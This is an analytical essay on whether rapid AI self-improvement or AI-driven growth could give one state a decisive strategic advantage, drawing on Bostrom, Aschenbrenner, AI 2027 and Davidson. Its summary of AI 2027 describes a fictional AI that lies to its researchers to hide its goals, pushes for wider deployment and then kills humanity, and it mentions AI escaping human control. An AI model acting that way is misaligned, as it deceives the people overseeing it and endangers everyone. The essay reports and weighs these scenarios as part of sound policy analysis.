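# How fast transformative AI will spread between states, and whether one state could gain a decisive advantage

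## The question and the terms it turns on

Great powers now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), but analysts disagree about what a lead in it would be worth. In most forecasts the United States has the best AI systems and China is its nearest rival, with a gap that observers usually put at months rather than years. One analyst expects that lead to end in American control of the world, while another expects China to have equivalent systems by the following year and the balance of power to look much as it did before. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody confident of predicting the outcome. One of those interviewed, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

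Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people often mean different things by "advanced AI". Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, though some authors set the bar at an ordinary worker's ability and others at an expert's. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. A state could have one of these without the next. For example, AI that took over most office work might transform an economy without ever reasoning better than a good physicist. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of the top laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years,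 but that other researchers are more sceptical.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months, while a slow one lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, reserved "fast" for a takeoff of hours, days or weeks. The usual reason to expect a rapid takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress accelerates.

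The speed of takeoff matters because it affects how large a lead in capability a project gets from a given lead in time. Bostrom illustrates this with made-up durations. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months of slow progress followed by three months of rapid progress in which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If one project starts six months before its rival, it reaches superintelligence when the rival is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months from its rapid phase. The projects are still six months apart, but one has a superintelligence and the other has something much nearer to human level. In a takeoff that ran at an even pace over twenty years, the same six months would hardly matter.

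### A decisive advantage and a merely large one

An AI project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term applies easily to the state that controls the project as well. Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. A government that could dominate the world might choose not to because it would have to give up too much, had moral scruples, or was unsure what would follow. If it did dominate the world, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

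This is a very high bar, and most advantages that states have sought fall well below it. If a country's economy grows two percentage points a year faster than its rival's for a decade, it ends up about a fifth larger relative to the rival's. That is a great success, but it doesn't by itself let the country conquer its rival. Better weapons can win a war that still does the winner more harm than good.

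Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes this point with Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The examples prove a little less than he suggests, because American forces overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003 and failed at running the country afterwards, which a sufficiently capable AI might conceivably make easier. They are still a good reason not to assume that a much more powerful state can dictate to others. Mateusz also describes intermediate cases, in which a state is sure to win a major war eventually but only with heavy losses, or bargains from a much stronger position but still has to compromise.

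Advocates of an American race to advanced AI tend not to use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, which seems unjustified for Amodei's, at least. Amodei's plan is for a coalition of democracies to gain the upper hand and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it, until its adversaries see that they are better off joining than competing. An adversary that can still refuse this offer is in a poor position, but it has not yet been dominated. An author who forecasts "superiority" may therefore not disagree with one who denies that AI will bring "dominance".

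### Three kinds of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of AI between and within states. The term can refer to the spread of the ability to build advanced AI, of access to AI that someone else has built, or of adoption, meaning the everyday use of AI in firms, offices and armed forces.

A country's level of AI use can differ greatly from its level of AI development. In Norway, 48.6 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* had named Norway, along with the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ireland, as a country that reached high use without developing frontier models. Microsoft (2026) ranks the United States first in both frontier models and AI infrastructure, but only 31.3 percent of its working-age population used AI,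 which put it 21st in the world, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

These figures are rough. Microsoft derives them from its own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, and counts a person as a user whether AI does half her job or she has used it once. Even so, the ranking by use differs widely from the ranking of AI builders.

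A country in Norway's position depends on decisions made elsewhere. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over, say, taxes. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, remove some of that risk because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and no one can withdraw it. But having a copy does not give a country the means to train the next model, which requires researchers and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. This is why Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, reserves the word "sovereignty" for countries that can design, train and run foundational systems themselves, rather than those that only have access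 to powerful tools.

Whether he is right depends on how AI develops. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that using AI will matter at least as much as inventing it. He thinks they will never catch up if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly.

### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the most useful overview of these disagreements. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems in the US government. They argue that every confident policy depends on unstated answers to three questions.

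They ask whether progress leads to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for an extended period and remains uneven, with brilliant results in mathematics or coding and weak ones in judgment. They also ask whether catching up is easy or hard. It is easy if rivals can steal a model or reproduce much of it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is hard if the frontier depends on hardware, expertise and infrastructure that nobody can copy like a file. Finally, they ask whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it expects it can imitate American breakthroughs later. Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations.

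| World | Progress | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American window |
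| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding contest in innovation |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles many earlier technologies |

World One and World Eight differ on every question. Sullivan and Feldman write that in World One, Washington might have to consider a second, equally secret Manhattan Project, and would tighten controls on chip exports as far as it could enforce them. If it reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop anyone else from doing so. In World Eight, American firms still lead in invention, but others copy them so easily that investors hesitate to pay for the next large model. Freely available models probably dominate, and the contest resembles the one over 5G mobile networks, which depended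 on whose equipment other countries installed.

Sullivan and Feldman do not predict which world is coming, and they acknowledge that each answer is a matter of degree. The answers also depend on policy and on one another. Export controls can make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, which would turn World Two into World One.

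The three questions have a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know whether one state could dominate. Sullivan and Feldman write that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could prove decisive, but none of the questions covers how. A state may be first to a superintelligence that others cannot copy and still have to put it to use in its factories and armed forces, and face a rival with nuclear weapons.

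### What a forecast of dominance needs

Anyone forecasting that one state will dominate through AI therefore has to show that the state has a lead, that the lead lasts or grows, that the state can turn it into power, and that this power survives whatever its rivals do in response.

Somebody will have a lead in transformative AI, and by default we should expect it to be months or a few years. Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic Cold War technologies. The gaps ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

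People disagree much more about whether the lead grows. Bostrom concedes that imitation normally helps the follower keep up, but he thinks a follower who drops too far behind may lose the ability to use what it copies. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against the opposing view that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the best, and that coalitions will form to offset the leader's edge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a middle position in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast change would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that a team with a budget of a billion dollars could become a thousand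 times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. This is a good argument about a small company, but a weaker one about the United States, which starts with a very large economy and the strongest of those militaries.

A state that leads in AI research then has to turn that lead into power. Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought this step would decide the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

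Finally, rivals can respond. They can start a crash programme, steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres, or attack before the gap becomes too large to close. In Pruet and colleagues' analysis, the state behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings its benefits gradually, but attacking starts to look less bad than waiting if a sudden jump is about to give its rival a decisive advantage. This complicates forecasts of dominance, because the abrupt progress that would widen a lead most also gives rivals the strongest motive to destroy it, at least if they see that progress coming.

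All four conditions have to hold, so moderate doubt about each can make the whole forecast unlikely. For illustration, if each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the forecast has about a 24 percent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A believer in an intelligence explosion would reply that a large enough lead makes the later conditions nearly certain, but that is a claim about adoption and war that needs its own evidence.

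The main positions in the debate differ on these conditions. Some people expect the outcome closest to world domination, in which rapid self-improvement turns a lead of months into a superiority that no rival could counter. Others expect one country to reach that superiority more slowly, by using AI to grow until its economy is larger than the rest of the world's combined. A third group expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They see it as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and comes to be used in most sectors but needs changes in other technologies to deliver its full benefits. They think the countries that adopt it best will gain a large but ordinary advantage. A fourth group, at the opposite end from the first, expects rivals to catch up within months, so that being first brings little lasting advantage.

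Nuclear weapons complicate all of these positions. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Such a state can make conquering it ruinous, however far behind it has fallen in AI, unless AI can take that capability away.

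## The case that rapid AI self-improvement could give one state a decisive lead

People who think one country could dominate all the others usually start by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one, as Bostrom does in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is several months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence before the rival's takeoff has begun. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it together, and none is far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If the takeoff and the gap are about equally long, either outcome is possible.

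On this argument, the leader has to reach the period of rapid progress first and keep its rivals from copying its discoveries. It doesn't need an unusually long lead, or more talent or money than the rest of the world combined. A lead like those of the Cold War would be enough if the takeoff were short.

Bostrom was at least as concerned with AI systems as with states. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, explains that if an AI could quickly grow beyond human control, it would be much more important for its developers to get its values right on the first try. This worry also applies to states, because a state gains from a superintelligence only if it does what the state wants.

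### How a lead of months could grow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single index of general capability. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since September 2024. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, which is close to common estimates of the American lead over China. At the current pace, that lead equals about 8 points (14 × 7/12).

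Now suppose the leader automates its research, which then runs ten times faster, and assume for the moment that its models also gain points ten times faster. Seven months later, the rival reaches the level where the leader began to accelerate. By then the leader has gained about 82 more points (140 × 7/12). Even if the rival then accelerates just as sharply, the gap stays at about 82 points for as long as both keep up that pace. That is ten times the original gap, although the lead in time is still seven months.

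The 82-point figure is too uncertain to take literally. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by only about 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. About 80 points separate Claude Fable 5 from Cerebras-GPT-13B, a small model from 2023 with one of the lowest scores in the data. A model 80 points above Claude Fable 5 would be far beyond any that anyone has tested, and a point at that level might not mean what it means today. The trend is also a straight line through only 13 models over 21 months. Models without the reasoning abilities introduced in September 2024 had been improving by only 6 points a year, so the pace has already changed once.

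Faster research doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor, either. *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario of an AI race by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. Automated researchers can find better algorithms sooner, but new chips and data centres still arrive at the normal rate. *AI 2027* therefore estimates that a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research would make overall progress only about five times as fast. On that estimate, the lead in the example would grow to about 41 points, still more than the whole rise since GPT-4.

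They also expect diminishing returns. Research that runs a hundred times faster reaches the limits of a given approach a hundred times sooner, and then slows down. A leader that got stuck this way would give its rival seven months to catch up.

### From superintelligence to military dominance

The best-known argument that a lead in AI would let a state win wars is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons soon after. He also expects robots to take over physical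 work, and the leading state's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, which would let it build many more weapons as well as better ones.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of what this would mean in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, had prepared its defences, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years and credits the result to advances such as guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

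The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that military dominance would take miraculous weapons. His conversion of years is also roughly right. If a century of progress takes a decade, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But at that rate a seven-month lead equals only about six years, and an army whose equipment is six years older than its enemy's would not be helpless. For seven months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance more than 40 times as fast as usual.

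Aschenbrenner also leaves out much of what happened in 1991. The coalition spent months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia almost undisturbed, then bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. It already had its weapons in quantity, and its soldiers had trained with them for years. A superintelligence would at first give a state designs, which the state would still have to build and learn to use. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The coalition fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in office for another twelve years. Dictating to a great power is a much larger aim.

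Aschenbrenner has a separate argument for shorter leads. He thinks that if the intelligence explosion is rapid, the first superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage before the leader has deployed them widely. They could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, or threaten every opposing leader with small swarms of drones. Hacking matters more for a lead of months, because software doesn't need new factories. It is also very speculative. No state has ever disabled a major power's armed forces this way, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how long the effect would last. He also claims that a leader with a couple of years' advantage could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, which is the most disputed part of his case.

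He still doesn't expect an easy American victory. He argues that China can make adequate AI chips, and that it built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories become much more secure. A two-year lead would give the United States time to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its AI was safe, but a two-month lead would not.

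Anthropic makes a similar case for a long lead but expects less from it. It thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and distilling American models. It calls such a lead "enormously advantageous", a weaker claim than calling it decisive.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its competitors by three to nine months. The best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in the middle of 2026, when China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, much of it older hardware. OpenBrain uses its models to improve its models, and by early 2026 this makes its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would otherwise be. Progress is three times as fast in January 2027, ten times as fast in June and about 50 times as fast in September.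 OpenBrain has superintelligence by December.

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the model responsible for the threefold speed-up, in February 2027. Until then China had been falling further behind, because its weaker models did less to accelerate its research. By August it is only two months behind. But China's DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain, so it can't run as many AI researchers or experiments. Its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore think the gap is more likely to grow again than to shrink.

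The theft makes the race more dangerous. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Later in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could have exposed its real goals. The company and senior defence officials must decide whether to return to a weaker model, knowing that China is close behind.

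In one ending they carry on. The government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and the administration, and the AI cites the race with China to argue for even wider deployment. It helps the United States build a robot economy and then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, the United States combines its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to a type of AI whose reasoning people can monitor. This produces a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials. China also has a superintelligence by then, but it is weaker and doesn't share its makers' goals. The United States secures the Chinese AI's cooperation by giving it resources in deep space.

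In the scenario's first ending, the United States wins the race and its own AI destroys it. In the second, a committee holds the power and bargains with the weaker side. Neither is a simple American victory over China, but the AI Futures Project's summary still concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

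The scenario is a careful guess about how a race might go, not evidence that it will go that way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that their forecasts become much less reliable after 2026, and that the progress they describe for 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the nine months between AI that outperforms the best human coders and full superintelligence would become almost four years. A six-month lead would then be much shorter than the takeoff, and a two-month lead would be trivial.

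The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates back. It chose 2027 for its first scenario because that was its single most likely year, although its median estimates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 it moved its median date for a superhuman coder back by another year and a half. Its follow-up scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments act. The delay matters less for the balance of power than it might seem, because Bostrom's argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts, not on when it starts. But the delay does give China more time to build chips and power stations.

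*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and let outsiders inspect everything except the model weights. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, write that the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions and leave a decade for making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In Bostrom's terms, the plan aims to make the takeoff so long that an ordinary lead can't be decisive.

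Aschenbrenner agrees that a short lead could be decisive but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a lead of a few months is enough to dominate the world, each side will be too tempted to cheat on an agreement. He contrasts this with the arms control agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Large data centres are hard to hide, but whether that is enough to make an agreement hold depends on how much progress a cheater could make with the compute it did manage to hide.

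### Whether a slower takeoff could be enough

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many companies and countries. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

He began by claiming that a technological lead of 30 years has been enough for world domination at several points since industrialisation. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, could have defeated the whole world of 1910. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also thought a project could keep its discoveries secret for long enough, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research.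 The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 produced too little for a modern army. This is a good point, and it applies to AI projects too. They depend on chips, electricity and equipment from the economy around them, and being decades ahead in algorithms doesn't provide these.

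Christiano objected to the secrecy because a project that keeps its technology to itself earns no money from it, while its competitors sell theirs and spend the proceeds on further research. He also thought AI progress came mostly from compute, data and other software, and much less from a few brilliant people's insights. The funding problem seems soluble, since a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, and a government can fund a secret project by taxing the rest of the economy as it grows. Christiano's doubts were also about companies, and he agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily.

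The most damaging reply came from Kokotajlo. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that "my original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. Similarly, if two AI projects each rely entirely on their own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same.

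If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research that its rival can also read, that research speeds up both of them. The leader's technological lead grows a little, but the time its rival needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks a great deal. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

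The seven-month example changes in the same way. Suppose the leader's progress speeds up tenfold, but the rival immediately gets nine-tenths of it and adds nothing of its own. After seven months the leader is about 16 points ahead, and the rival could close that gap in about a month and a half. The gap was 82 points in the original example only because the leader kept all its discoveries to itself.

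Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation to support this. The correction weakens *AI 2027* less, because most of the progress in that scenario happens inside one company, which keeps its best models for its own use, and rivals have to steal the research it doesn't publish.

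### Whether the leader could act on its lead

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that a lead is useless unless the leading state is united, keeps its lead hidden from rivals and is willing to act.

The United States does not currently act as a single competitor in AI, because several companies are competing to build the best AI and none of them has an army. People who think a decisive lead is possible expect the government to step in once it sees what is at stake. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. The government could probably do something like this, but three months of arguing about it would use up much of a seven-month lead. The government would also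 need control of the AI itself, which it loses in the first ending of *AI 2027*.

The leader's advantage depends less on secrecy than on its rivals having no good response in the time available. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies know about OpenBrain's models for most of the scenario, and this isn't enough for China to catch up. Rivals would have plenty of time to agree on a response if takeoff lasted a year, but little if it lasted a few weeks. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before it has built defences. Since large data centres are easy to find and impossible to move quickly, this looks like a more serious problem for the case for a decisive lead than political disunity.

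Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to make a deal with China rather than to conquer other countries. Once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. For the plan to work, China has to believe that the United States would win a war, even if the United States doesn't want one.

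A decisive lead may be hard to establish over a rival with nuclear weapons. As Rodriguez points out in her summary of an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, nobody can test a first strike on the actual target. A government might therefore have a decisive advantage without being sure of it, and be almost as cautious as one that had none.

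## The case that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate the world without a war, by growing until every other economy was tiny next to its own. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He uses "AGI" more broadly than most authors, to include robots that can do physical work as well as AI that can do cognitive work. He calls the essay speculative, and tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a large and deliberate effort to stop others from copying its technology.

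### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Suppose one produces 60 units a year and the other 40, and both grow by 3 percent a year. After 50 years they produce about 263 and 175 units, and the larger one still accounts for 60 percent of the total.

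Davidson thinks AGI would probably break this pattern. Today a country can use extra output to build more machines but not more workers, and extra machines add little without people to run them. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more labour, which then produces more output. The extra labour also does research that makes each robot more productive, so the economy grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

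Davidson illustrates it with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is the economy's size at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate. If k is 1/6000, the economy of 60 initially grows by 1 percent a year and the economy of 40 by 0.67 percent.

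| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By year 99 the larger economy is growing by 100 percent a year and the smaller one by 2 percent. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so it can't hold until then. A shortage of energy, land or materials would slow growth first.

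The smaller economy reaches 60 in year 50 and stays exactly 50 years behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the lead in time stays constant while the gap in size grows. In Davidson's example, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. The argument works only if growth becomes about that fast. Davidson thinks it could become much faster, because at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks.

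The example leaves out almost everything that connects real economies. The two countries don't trade or copy each other, and neither government tries to stop the other. They also get AGI on the same day. The equation treats output as a single good, although an economy needs roads, chips and robots in the right proportions. It also makes growth depend on the total size of a country's economy, but Singapore, with a far smaller economy than India, grew faster for most of the past sixty years.

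### Why a leader would need half of world output

Singapore could do this because it bought machines and ideas from everyone else. Davidson argues that once countries trade, the larger trading bloc, rather than the larger country, grows faster. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Above that share, it can also demand favourable terms of trade, because everyone knows it would outgrow the rest even without trade.

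The United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Davidson compares this with Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The American share is already 25 percent and can't rise eightfold, so he multiplies the ratio of the American economy to the rest of the world's by eight instead. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output, which he rounds to about 70. By the same method, China's share would rise from 20 percent to two-thirds.

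His arithmetic is right, but Britain is a weak precedent. Its rise took 400 years, more than half of them before the industrial revolution, and left it with about a twelfth of world output. Britain's share grew by only seven percentage points, whereas the American share would have to grow by 48 to reach 73 percent. To do that in ten years, the American economy would have to outgrow the rest of the world's by about 23 percent a year. Reaching half of world output would be easier, since the American economy would only have to triple relative to the rest, or outgrow it by about 12 percent a year for ten years.

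An alliance could pass the threshold without any such boom. Davidson puts the European Union at 15 percent of world output, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. Adding the United States brings the total to 50.5 percent. On these rough figures, the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

A country with half of world output could still depend on others. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 percent of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. He thinks the leader would be more likely to withdraw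 from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. It might also negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and still left it on course to pull ahead.

This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only halved, a leader that started with 60 percent of world output would end with 50 percent. The others might well lose less, because they would still have access to one another's suppliers, including ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

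### Copying, and where the factories would be

Davidson is least certain about how much copying would help other countries keep up. Countries behind the leader can imitate technologies the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. Rivals can copy AI too. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computation to answer. Davidson thinks that announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and reverse-engineer any chip or robot they can buy.

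Davidson expects the economics of AGI to make the problem worse. AGI would give the United States an enormous supply of cognitive labour, but that labour is worth most when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell to whoever had them. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in their existing factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany, and so on. If several American companies offer similar AI, German firms may keep most of the profit.

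A serious problem for the growth argument is that the robots that are supposed to multiply quickly would mostly do so outside the leading country. Davidson suggests that American companies might buy the world's factories over time, or instruct their AI not to help foreign customers copy new technology. But a factory in Germany counts towards German output even if an American company owns it, and the German government can tax it.

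Davidson thinks the United States wouldn't outgrow the world by accident. When an American company sells advanced technology abroad, buyer and seller both gain, and the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the technology. This lowers America's future share of world output, but the seller has no reason to care. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that make Americans richer, and American companies might lose customers to Chinese AI companies as a result. It would also have to block sales to friendly democracies, which many Americans would dislike.

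A small group that seized power in the United States might do this anyway, especially if obedient AI ran the government for it. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

People might refuse to join such a bloc for fear that some of its members would later outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson answers that people might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises that nobody could break, but he finds two other replies more persuasive. A bloc may share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, that no smaller group could use against the rest. And if a single country outgrows the world, its government can stop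 half the country from breaking away.

An alliance has no such government. By Davidson's figures, the United States would also supply 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, so it would need only one partner to form a majority within the bloc. That gives the smaller allies a good reason to keep trading with China.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates copying. He had argued in 2019 that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research, and in an online discussion of the essay he added that both would decline. Once AI systems replace human researchers, no human knows the most important secrets, and a foreign government can't plant a human spy in a team of AI systems. He expects it to be much easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He also expects the side with better AI to be harder to hack.

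Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that companies reveal more through what they sell and publish. He also thought that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with clues such as the finished product.

Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Davidson pictured a Germany with access to AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps because American companies sold it. Kokotajlo pictured a leader months ahead of everyone else, with rivals who had only human engineers or much weaker AI. He pointed out that in *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still can't match the best human researchers. By the time German engineers had copied a product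 with that project's help, the product would probably be obsolete. Davidson accepted that this was plausible.

He still thought rivals could recover later. Software improvements must run out eventually, and other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building a robot economy took many more years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow while software is still improving, so a leader with a six-month head start would already have more than half of the output that matters for future growth.

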